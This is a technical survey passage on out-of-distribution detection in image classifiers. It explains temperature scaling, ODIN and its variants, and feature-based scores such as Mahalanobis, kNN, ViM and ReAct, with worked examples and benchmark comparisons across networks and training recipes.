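The same kind of expansion gives a very different result for the energy score:

T log[exp(f_1/T) + ... + exp(f_K/T)] ≈ T log K + f_mean + Var(f)/(2T)

Var(f) is the variance of the logits. The first term is the same for every input and the last term vanishes as T grows, so at high T the energy score ranks inputs by their average logit, regardless of whether any class stands out. For example, at T = 1 an input with logits 9, 0 and 0 has an energy score of 9.00, and an input with logits 4, 3 and 3 has a score of 4.55. Their average logits are 3 and 3.33, so at a high temperature the second input scores higher.

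The average logit is an unpromising score for an ordinary classifier because training does little to raise it for ID images, as the previous section explained. Training mainly raises the logit of the correct class, which influences the energy score less as T increases.

Liu and colleagues tested the energy score at temperatures from 1 to 1,000 on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. FPR95 got worse as the temperature rose, so they recommend T = 1. ODIN's high temperature therefore does not necessarily suit the energy score, even though both scores use the same logits.

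De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, give names to the two kinds of evidence involved. Sharpness is f_max − f_mean, and level is how high the logits are in absolute terms. Adding the same number to every logit raises the level and leaves the sharpness unchanged, so neither can be worked out from the other. The effect of temperature on the two scores is then:

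| Score | T close to zero | Very high T |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | gap between the two largest logits | sharpness |
| Energy | largest logit (MaxLogit) | average logit |

MaxLogit is the sum of the average logit and the sharpness, so it uses both as evidence. Applying the same temperature to all inputs doesn't change how MaxLogit ranks them.

De la Jara and colleagues measure level by the largest logit, whereas energy at a high temperature measures it by the average logit. In a detector that combined several kinds of evidence, they obtained an average FPR95 of 30.5% with the largest logit and 35.6% with the average logit.

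### The same temperature on a different logit scale

Whether a temperature is high depends on how far apart the logits are. If a network's logits all become 100 times smaller, T = 1 gives the same ranking as T = 100 did before. A developer who calibrates a network by halving its logits, then uses the halved values to compute the energy score, has in effect raised the score's temperature from 1 to 2.

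The difference is extreme for CLIP, a vision-language model that turns an image and a text into vectors and scores how well they match. Given the names of the ID classes as texts, CLIP can classify images without further training. Its basic score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1 and in practice varies little from one class name to another, whereas an ordinary classifier's logits often differ by ten or more.

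Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with one of 1,000 class names and 0.20 with all the others. A second image has a cosine of 0.21 with every name, so it matches none in particular. At T = 1, their energy scores are 7.108 and 7.118, so the second image wrongly ranks as more in-distribution. At T = 0.01, the scores are 0.300 and 0.279, and the first image correctly ranks higher.

De la Jara and colleagues tested energy at T = 1 on CLIP's cosines, with ImageNet as the ID data. Its FPR95 was 97.0% and its AUROC was 42.7%, worse than chance, while MaxLogit on the same cosines had an FPR95 of 72.7%. The recommendation to use T = 1 is based on networks for which energy at that temperature is close to MaxLogit. For CLIP's cosines, T = 1 is so high that energy measures little except their average.

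The scale matters for MSP too. CLIP normally multiplies its cosines by a learned factor of about 100 before the softmax. MCM, a widely used score for CLIP, omits this factor, so the two scores are the same formula at different temperatures. When the ID data were photographs of 200 bird species, FPR95 was 77% with the factor and 23% without it. A likely reason is that similar species have cosines close to the highest one. With the factor, the score depends mainly on the gap between the highest cosine and the next, so similar species lower it, whereas without the factor the highest cosine is compared with the average of all 200, and similar species have much less effect.

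De la Jara and colleagues found that replacing MCM with plain sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on their main benchmarks. MCM has already reached its high-temperature limit, so raising T to ODIN's 1,000 would add almost nothing.

A score can also measure sharpness using only some of the classes. LogitGap, a score from 2025, compares the largest logit with a selection of the others. On CLIP with ImageNet as the ID data, its FPR95 was slightly lower than MCM's (59.1% against 60.0%). With handwritten digits as the ID data, its FPR95 was much higher than MCM's (50.7% against 30.8%).

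A published temperature T is incomplete without the scale of the logits it applies to. Before reusing it on another network, a practitioner can compare the typical spread of logits in the two networks and scale T in proportion. This reproduces the score's intended behaviour, but whether the ID and OOD data differ in sharpness or in level still depends on the ID domain.

### How ODIN works

ODIN combines a high temperature with a change to the image, which its authors call input preprocessing. For each image x, it takes these steps:

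1. Run the network on the image, divide the logits by T, and find the predicted class and its softmax probability.
2. Calculate the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to every pixel value. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the network more confident.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount ε in that direction.
4. Run the network on the altered image and calculate the MSP at the same temperature.
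5. Accept the image if this score is above the threshold, and keep the class predicted for the original image.

ODIN changes the image x to x + ε sign(∇ log MSP(x)). The published formula is equivalent but has two minus signs, which cancel. The change raises the network's confidence in the class it has already chosen, while an adversarial attack uses similarly small changes to lower its confidence in the correct class.

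The perturbation raises the score of every image, ID or OOD, as long as ε is small. The method works only if it raises ID scores more than OOD scores. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for OOD images with the same score.

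At a high temperature we can write the result in terms of sharpness. ODIN then ranks images by approximately

sharpness(x) + ε ‖∇ sharpness(x)‖₁

where the double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. Take an ID image with a sharpness of 7.0 and a gradient sum of 2,000, and an OOD image with a sharpness of 7.5 and a gradient sum of 500. With ε = 0.0014, a value that often worked best on CIFAR-10, their scores are 9.8 and 8.2, so the change to the pixels puts the ID image ahead. If ε is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

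Because of the extra steps, ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image. It also needs access to the network's gradients, which a service that returns only predictions does not provide.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for some of the original experiments. DenseNet is a type of convolutional network. The last two rows use a network trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, with the other 20 as OOD data.

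| Network | ID data | OOD data | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 23.4 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 47.2 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| DenseNet | 80 classes | other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 |
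| WideResNet-40-4 | 80 classes | other 20 classes | 82.4 | 78.4 |

The result in the first row, which also appears in the abstract, made ODIN well known. The gain was much smaller on a WideResNet with the same images, and it almost disappeared when the OOD images came from the same source as the ID images. For the 80-class networks, the best temperature for detecting the other 20 classes was 1 on all three architectures tested, so raising the temperature gave no benefit.

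An example from the paper suggests why. The 80-class network produced similar logits for an apple, which was one of its classes, and a red pepper, which was not. For both images, several other logits were close to the largest. The argument for a high temperature relies on ID images having a distinctive pattern of logits, but near-OOD images can have the same pattern.

ODIN is no longer among the best detectors on these benchmarks, and even plain energy often matches it. On the WideResNets of Liu and colleagues, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 74.64% for ODIN and 73.60% for energy. On a DenseNet, it was 58.14% for ODIN and 68.45% for energy, according to figures collected in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024).

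### Choosing the settings without OOD images

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD collection. They set aside 1,000 of its images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. This gave ODIN an advantage over MSP, because its settings were chosen using examples of the kind of images it would have to reject. Someone installing a detector rarely has such examples.

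In reply, they wrote that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant", and tested this by tuning on one collection and measuring FPR95 on the others. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning collections gave identical results on almost every test. Tuning on the seventh, the cropped LSUN scenes, roughly doubled FPR95 on three other collections, for instance from 7.5% to 14.9% on resized Tiny ImageNet, although this was still far below MSP's 40.7%. The best ε for the cropped scenes was zero, so the higher figures probably show the effect of temperature alone.

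This reply covers a narrow range of cases, because all the tuning collections were scenes, objects or noise, and the ID data were always CIFAR-10. Elsewhere in the paper, the best settings vary much more. On the 80-class DenseNet, they were T = 1,000 and an ε of at least 0.002 for the photograph collections, but T = 1 and ε = 0.0002 for the 20 held-out classes. For cropped LSUN scenes, the best ε on a WideResNet-28-10 was 0 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 0.0038 with CIFAR-100. Settings tuned in one domain may therefore be wrong in another, even if the OOD images stay the same.

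In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) aim to remove the need for OOD images. They fix T at 1,000, try six values of ε on unlabelled ID validation images, and choose the one that gives the highest average score. They reason that an ε that raises ID scores a lot should also separate them from OOD scores. This is plausible given the original observation about gradients, but the procedure does not measure OOD scores.

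They also train a new kind of classifier, in which each logit is a quotient:

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

Here g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the features of the image, so it acts as a temperature learned for each input. The softmax gives the probability of a class assuming that the input is ID. By the rule for conditional probability, this equals the probability that the input is both ID and in that class, divided by the probability that it is ID. If these are 0.09 and 0.1 for an OOD image, the softmax gives a misleading 0.9. Hsu and colleagues hope that h_i and g will come to behave like the two probabilities, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. They use the largest h_i as the score. Unlike ODIN, the method requires training the network from the start.

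The following FPR95 figures, in percent, are for DenseNets. "Tuned ODIN" used OOD images to choose its settings, and its results come from an earlier paper with separately trained networks. "ID-only ODIN" uses the new way of choosing ε. The last column is for the new classifier with h_i as the cosine between the feature vector and the vector for class i.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Tuned ODIN | ID-only ODIN | New classifier |
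|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7 | 3.8 | 40.8 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

Without OOD tuning, ODIN lost most of its advantage over MSP on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the ID-only version beat the OOD-tuned one on two of the three collections. Having less information could hardly have caused this, which suggests that the networks themselves differed. The new classifier did best throughout, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about one point lower.

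Its advantage did not extend to all kinds of shift. Hsu and colleagues also used DomainNet, which has pictures of the same 345 classes in several styles, including photographs and sketches. They trained a network on photographs of about half the classes. When the OOD images were photographs of the remaining classes, a purely semantic shift, the AUROC was 75.1% for MSP, 69.9% for ID-only ODIN and 69.8% for the new classifier. When the OOD images were quick line drawings of the known classes, a purely covariate shift, the figures were 78.8%, 96.4% and 96.9% respectively.

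These results agree with the weak gains on the held-out CIFAR classes. Raising the temperature and perturbing the pixels help most when OOD images look different from the training images, and may worsen detection when the images differ only in content. If a user wants the classifier to accept drawings of known classes, flagging more line drawings as OOD would mean more false alarms.

### A temperature for each input

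Some later post-hoc methods also give each input its own temperature, but calculate it from the features of a trained network. Unlike a single T shared by all inputs, these temperatures can change the ranking by MaxLogit because they add evidence that the logits do not contain.

Adaptive Temperature Scaling, by Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, in *ATS*, compares activations throughout the network with those for the training images. At each of several layers, it takes the average activation for the input, counting negative values as zero. It then finds the fraction F of training images with an average no higher than this, and calculates a p-value:

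p = 2 min(F, 1 − F)

The p-value is small if the activation is unusually low or unusually high. The temperature combines all the layers:

T(x) = −2 [log p_1 + ... + log p_L]

With four layers, the temperature is 5.5 if every p-value is 0.5 and 55.3 if every p-value is 0.001. Dividing by the temperature reduces a largest logit of 10 to 1.8 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so the input with unusual activations gets a much lower MaxLogit. An activation outside the whole training range gives a p-value of zero and therefore an infinite temperature, so an implementation needs a lower limit on p.

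ATS requires training images but no OOD images. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered the average FPR95 over eight OOD collections from 78.46% to 31.21% for MSP and from 54.28% to 36.67% for ODIN. One of the largest gains was on handwritten digits, where MSP's FPR95 fell from 81.56% to 6.23%. On Places365, a collection of scenes, it rose from 82.28% to 86.98%. Krumpl and colleagues report that they could not extract useful information from the intermediate layers for that collection. The improvement averaged 7.9 points across seven scores with ImageNet as the ID data, compared with 29.6 points with CIFAR-100.

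Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic's method, LTS, needs only the input's features. It adds up all the activations in the layer before the logits, divides this sum by the sum of the largest 5%, and squares the result to get a factor S(x). (One description in the paper omits the square, but the algorithm includes it.) It then multiplies the logits by S(x), which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/S(x), and calculates the energy score at T = 1.

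If the largest 5% of activations make up a quarter of the total, the factor is 4², or 16. If they make up half, it is 2², or 4. In the networks studied, OOD images more often had a few abnormally strong activations, which gave them a smaller factor. Multiplying the logits by this factor also widens the gaps between them so much that the energy score nearly equals the largest scaled logit. LTS therefore ranks most images by approximately S(x) times MaxLogit.

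For a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the ID data, LTS averaged an FPR95 of 19.92% across four far-OOD collections, compared with 58.41% for energy. The gain was smaller on near-OOD images, where AUROC rose from 75.89% to 81.35%. The objection to ODIN applies in a milder form to the 5% setting, because Djurisic and colleagues chose it by comparing results on benchmark OOD data. However, they used the same value for every dataset and network.

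LTS transfers less well to other types of network. In transformers many features are negative, so Djurisic and colleagues set those to zero before calculating S(x). When they combined LTS with ReAct, a method that clips unusually large activations, average FPR95 was 19.74% on a ResNet-50 and 57.59% on a vision transformer, though they describe the loss of performance on such networks as slight. LTS still helped on the transformer, where ReAct alone had an average FPR95 of 64.99%.

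Both methods also depend on the zero point of the logits. Raising the temperature moves every logit towards zero, which lowers MaxLogit if the largest logit is positive. If all the logits are negative, it raises both MaxLogit and the energy calculated from the scaled logits. The higher temperature given to a suspicious input would then raise its score. Cross-entropy training does not fix the zero point, so anyone applying ATS or LTS to a new network should first check that the largest logits of typical inputs are positive. MSP combined with ATS avoids this problem because it depends only on the gaps between logits.

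## Scoring from internal features, and matching the score to the network

The last layer of a classifier discards much of what the network has computed about an image. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, computes 2,048 features for each image and, when classifying into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, converts them into 1,000 logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. An OOD image can differ from every training image along those directions and still get the same MSP and energy score as an ID image. Scores based on features can detect such differences, but most of these scores need the training images or statistics calculated from them.

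### Distance to the class means

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a cloud of feature vectors and measures how far an input lies from the nearest cloud's centre, relative to the cloud's spread. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed it as a detector. Setting it up takes one pass through the ID training images. The developer averages the feature vectors of each class c to get its mean μ_c, then calculates one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around their class means. For an input with feature vector h, the score is

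s(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse of Σ gives a deviation less weight in directions where the training features vary more.

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, cat with mean (0, 0) and truck with mean (0, 8). Within each class, the first feature has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the features are uncorrelated. A new photograph of a cat has features (3, 0), and an OOD image has features (0, 2). Both are closer to the cat mean than to the truck mean.

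| Input | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis score | Score with the covariance of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph (3, 0) | 3 | −9/4 = −2.25 | −9/4 = −2.25 |
| OOD image (0, 2) | 2 | −4/0.25 = −16 | −4/16.25 = −0.25 |

The OOD image has a smaller Euclidean distance to the cat mean than the real cat photograph does. The Mahalanobis score ranks them correctly because the cat photograph is 1.5 standard deviations from that mean and the OOD image is four.

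The last column shows the effect of an easy coding mistake, using the covariance of the whole dataset as Σ. Σ has to be the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the two differ. In the example, the gap between the cat and truck means adds 16 to the variance of the second feature, so the OOD image's deviation looks small and the order is wrong again.

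Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes is partly a necessity. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that a covariance matrix for n features has no inverse if it is estimated from fewer than n samples. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, too few for a separate matrix over 2,048 features, but its total of well over a million is enough for a shared one.

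The formula assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites as evidence the finding that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance classified about as well as the softmax, or better. This supports the assumption for ID images but doesn't show where OOD images fall.

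Real features do not always behave like those in the example. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian clusters to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the score into plain Euclidean distance. As they did this, the model fitted the ID data less well, but its OOD detection steadily improved. The Mahalanobis score gives the most weight to directions in which training features barely vary, and OOD images do not necessarily differ from ID images in those directions.

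The original detector also shifted the pixels slightly to reduce the distance, much as ODIN does to raise confidence. It calculated the distance at several layers and combined the layers using weights from a logistic regression, which must be fitted on examples of inputs to reject as well as inputs to accept. Comparing published Mahalanobis results therefore requires checking whether they come from this version or from the simple formula applied to the last layer of features.

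### Distance to the nearest training images

A class mean can be a poor summary. If half the images in a class show a bird in flight and half show it on the water, the mean may fall between two clusters, where there are no training images at all. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score avoids this by comparing the input with individual training images. In the version from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), the developer divides every feature vector by its length and stores the results for the training set. For a new input with normalised features z, the score is

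s(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th closest stored vector. Because all the vectors have length one, the distance depends only on the angle between them. It is 0.35 for an angle of 20 degrees and 1 for an angle of 60 degrees. The normalisation removes the length of the feature vector, which strongly affects energy and MaxLogit, so kNN can rank images quite differently from those scores.

The choice of k matters most for small datasets. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual training image can make an OOD input look familiar. If k exceeds the number of training images in a class, the k-th neighbour of even a typical image from that class must belong to another class. A k of 500, for example, is therefore possible for ImageNet but unsuitable for a dataset with 200 images per class. The score requires all the training vectors at test time, but approximate search takes milliseconds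 even for billions of vectors, according to the paper that proposed the score.

### The part of the features that training data rarely use

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine features with logits. They observed that some OOD images are easy to identify from their features and hard to identify from their logits, while for others it is the other way round. Their score, virtual-logit matching, adds an imaginary OOD class to the classifier. *In or Out?* (2023) sets out the calculation, which has four steps:

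1. Shift the feature vectors so that the last layer's constants drop out, and find the D directions that account for most of the training features. These directions span the principal space.
2. Remove the part of the input's feature vector that lies in the principal space, and measure the length r(x) of what remains, the residual.
3. Multiply r(x) by a constant α. The developer sets α so that, averaged over the training images, α r(x) equals the largest logit.
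4. Use α r(x) as the logit of the extra class, and apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits.

The probability of the extra class is high for OOD inputs, so its sign has to change to match the convention used here. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(α r(x)) gives a simpler form:

p_OOD = 1 / [1 + exp(S(x) − α r(x))]

Here S(x) is the energy score at T = 1. ViM therefore ranks inputs by S(x) − α r(x), the energy score minus a penalty for the residual. Suppose the largest logit averages 10 on the training images and the residual averages 2, so α is 5. An ID image with an energy score of 10 and a residual of 2 scores 10 − 10 = 0, and the extra class gets a probability of 50%. An OOD image with the same energy score but a residual of 3 scores 10 − 15 = −5, and the extra class gets a probability of 99.3%.

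Adding a constant to every logit changes the penalty, because it changes α, which sets the weight of the residual.

### Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations

Activation shaping alters the features themselves and then calculates the logits and the energy score as usual. The method in *ReAct* (2021) replaces every activation h_j in the last feature layer by

min(h_j, c)

where c is a percentile of the activations on ID data. With the 90th percentile, clipping affects only the largest tenth of ID activations.

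Suppose a class's logit is the sum of four features. An ID image has the features 2, 2, 2 and 2, for a logit of 8. An OOD image has the features 0, 0, 0 and 9, for a logit of 9, so it looks more in-distribution. Clipping each feature at 3 leaves the ID logit at 8 and lowers the OOD logit to 3. This works because, in a conventionally trained ResNet-50, the average activation is nearly the same from unit to unit for ID images, but lower and more variable for OOD images (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026, *One Model, Many Behaviors*).

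ASH sets an image's smallest activations to zero and enlarges the rest. SCALE keeps all the activations and multiplies them by a factor that differs between images. The factor depends on how evenly the activation spreads over the features, which LTS also uses to set its temperature. In the example, the ratio of total activation to the largest activation is 4 for the ID image and 1 for the OOD image, so rescaling by such a ratio favours the ID image. The methods perform very different operations, since ReAct trims the largest activations and ASH removes the smallest, but all these methods rely on how activation sizes differ between ID and OOD images.

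All three can change which logit is largest. To keep the classifier's accuracy, a developer can take the predicted class from the original features and use the altered ones only for the score.

The practical requirements differ considerably:

| Score | Stored from the ID training data | Calculated for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | K class means and one covariance matrix | distance to the nearest mean |
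| kNN | every training feature vector | distance to the k-th nearest vector |
| ViM | the principal space and α | energy score and residual |
| ReAct | one clipping level | energy score of clipped features |
| ASH and SCALE | nothing, once someone has chosen a percentile | energy score of rescaled features |

### Convolutional networks and transformers

In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison, described earlier, the best score depended on the type of network. They trained the convolutional VGG-13 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer (ViT). The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and Tiny ImageNet.

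Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the OOD collections into near, mid and far by measuring how close CLIP's image vectors for each collection were to those for the ID data. The groups change with the ID data. House numbers and LSUN scenes are both mid-distance for CIFAR-10, but for Tiny ImageNet, house numbers are far and LSUN scenes are near. The OOD tests excluded ID images that the classifier got wrong, so flagging ordinary mistakes could not improve a score's results.

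On the VGG-13, energy, MaxLogit and NNGuide shared the lead for near shifts. NNGuide combines energy with similarity to the nearest training features. The geometric scores that led for more distant data included fDBD, which measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, and class-typical matching, which compares the direction of the features with the direction typical of a class. Class-typical matching was repeatedly among the leaders on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

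The gradient-based score that did well on the ViT is GradNorm. It measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change if training pushed the output towards equal probabilities. In its usual form it equals

(|h_1| + ... + |h_n|) × (|p_1 − 1/K| + ... + |p_K − 1/K|)

so it is high when the features are large and the class probabilities are uneven. The other leading score there, kernel-PCA reconstruction error, resembles ViM's residual. It applies a nonlinear transformation to the features, keeps only the main directions of the training data, and measures how much of the input this leaves out. Both stayed competitive at all three distances, but GradNorm did better with more classes and kernel PCA with fewer. ViM was among the leaders for near and far shifts on the ViT, but not for mid-distance ones.

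The number of classes also affected whether Monte Carlo dropout helped. This method runs the network 50 times, switching off a random set of activations each time, and the detector uses all the results. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared the best detector with and without dropout by AUGRC, the probability that a detector accepts an input on which the classifier fails, averaged over thresholds. Every OOD input counts as a failure, and a lower AUGRC is better. Each ID dataset had nine tests, one on its own test set and one on each of eight OOD collections.

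| ID data | Classes | Tests in which dropout had the lower AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 of 9 |
| CIFAR-100, merged classes | 20 | 5 of 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5 of 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 9 of 9 |

Most of the gains were small. For example, AUGRC fell from 220.0 to 215.7 with Tiny ImageNet as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Tiny ImageNet also differs from the CIFAR datasets in more than its number of classes.

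Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the difference between networks in terms of neural collapse, a regular arrangement that features often approach late in training. Each class's features converge on their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its mean. A typical ID image then has a cosine close to 1 with its own class mean. The cosine between any two class means, measured from their common centre, is −1/(K − 1), or about −0.005 for 200 classes. An OOD image whose features fall in the gaps between means has a clearly lower cosine with the nearest mean, so scores that compare an input with class means or nearby training images work well.

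The VGG-13 trained on Tiny ImageNet was close to this arrangement. The ViT was further from it on every dataset, so closeness to a class mean was less informative for the ViT. This fits the rankings, but it explains only why ID features lie near the class means, not whether OOD features fall in the gaps between them. When Li and colleagues showed dogs to a network trained on cats, airplanes and trucks, the dogs' features overlapped almost exactly with the cats' features.

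The comparison also cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. The ViT was pretrained on a large dataset that may have included images like those in the OOD collections, while the VGG-13 had no such pretraining. The result therefore shows a difference between these two ways of producing a classifier and does not establish a general rule about transformers.

### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

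Even when the architecture and ID data stay the same, how a network is trained can decide whether a detector works. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that other developers had trained on ImageNet in different ways. Some networks had trained on adversarially altered images, some on heavily augmented ones, and some had first learned features without labels. The eight OOD datasets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

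The clearest results are for training recipes meant to raise accuracy. MixUp trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The "TorchVision 2" recipe, from a popular software library, uses both and adds further regularisation. The table's figures are percentages, and the OOD data are iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals.

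| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

(The code builds on OpenOOD, so FPR95 here probably counts OOD inputs as positive.)

Accuracy rises down the table while both detectors get worse, and ReAct goes from much better than MaxLogit to worse than it. Poor settings are an unlikely cause, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors on held-out ID and OOD images instead of using the published defaults. They traced the change to the features, which the newer recipes compress. TorchVision 2 increased the share of near-zero activations more than a hundredfold. The activation pattern that ReAct relies on progressively changed, and the largest logits of ID and OOD images overlapped more.

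Across all the networks, accuracy predicted detection performance poorly. Among networks no more accurate than the original, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of these networks were adversarially trained. Among networks more accurate than the original, the correlation was −0.08, so AUROC declined only slightly on average as accuracy rose, although some training recipes lowered it steeply.

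Krumpl and colleagues also split the variation in AUROC into its sources. The category of OOD data accounted for 34%, the choice of network for 10%, and the choice of detector for 7%. The particular combination of detector and network accounted for another 21%, which rose to about a third when they left out the near-OOD data, on which most detectors do poorly. A ranking of detectors on one network therefore leaves out much of what determines how well they do on another.

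SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely between networks. GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations at many layers with those of the training data, ranked 6.54 on average and varied much less. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the original one. Krumpl and colleagues recommend the usual benchmark leaders for conventionally trained networks, and kNN, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a distance calculated for the training data as a whole, for networks with newer recipes or strong regularisation.

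A smaller test on four vision transformers gave similar results. kNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance still performed fairly well, while activation shaping got much worse. These transformers had trained only on ImageNet, so extra pretraining data cannot explain the result. GradNorm's results were less favourable in this study than in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's. It was among the weaker detectors on the ResNet-50 networks, and its best or near-best results were on the original network.

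### Changing the training objective

It seems sensible to train the network on distances if the score is a distance between features. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy with three alternatives on a ResNet-18.

Triplet loss takes an image a, an image p of the same class and an image n of another class. With D for the squared distance between feature vectors, the loss is

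max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 1)

so the network incurs no loss once the image from the other class is further away by at least 1. Prototype loss learns a central point for each class, turns the distances to these points into class probabilities, and pulls each image towards its own point. Average-precision loss trains each class's output to rank images of that class above all others.

The table gives AUROC in percent for near-OOD and far-OOD data, averaged over five training runs. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

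| Training loss | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 / 90.98 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Triplet | 88.85 / 92.25 | 76.95 / 80.50 | 74.44 / 84.70 |
| Prototype | 87.87 / 91.28 | 79.95 / 79.85 | 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Average precision | 88.80 / 92.34 | 79.32 / 77.68 | 82.47 / 90.54 |

Triplet loss did slightly better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but much worse on ImageNet-200. Its features were also worse for recognising known classes there, with a classification accuracy of 68.1% against 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets become harder to form when there are many classes.

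The experiment compares pairs of losses and scores. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used MSP or the entropy of the class probabilities. The experiment did not apply the nearest-neighbour score to the cross-entropy networks, so it does not show whether triplet training helps that score. The results do support keeping cross-entropy as the default when the detector also has to work with many classes.

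### Unusual features, uncertain labels and OOD inputs

Li and colleagues' objection still applies when the score is matched to the network. Feature scores measure whether the features look unusual, and logit scores measure whether the label is uncertain. Neither score gives the probability that the input is OOD.

To show that uncertainty about an image's label is different from the image being OOD, Li and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given more than one valid label. A picture of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which to name. These photographs are ID, but logit scores separated them from a set of OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores did no better than chance on OOD images of striped textures, which the classifier labeled as confidently as ID images.

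Measurements by Krumpl and colleagues support this part of the objection for MSP but not for every score. The researchers calculated AUROC, in percent, separately for ID images that the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and averaged the results over the 56 networks.

| Score | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID images |
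|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| kNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

MSP often fails to distinguish hard ID images from OOD images. GRAM cannot identify classification errors, so it separates OOD images equally well from correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. On the original ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated OOD images from misclassified ID images better than chance. Krumpl and colleagues take this as evidence that the detectors do more than find classification errors.

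The objection to feature scores stands even though GRAM does not depend on the label. To find out how much of the error in feature scores is avoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images. An actual detector could not do this, because it has no OOD examples. Even this "oracle" made errors on difficult OOD data. For the largest network they tested, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect. A nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, so their description of the shortfall as irreducible is too strong.

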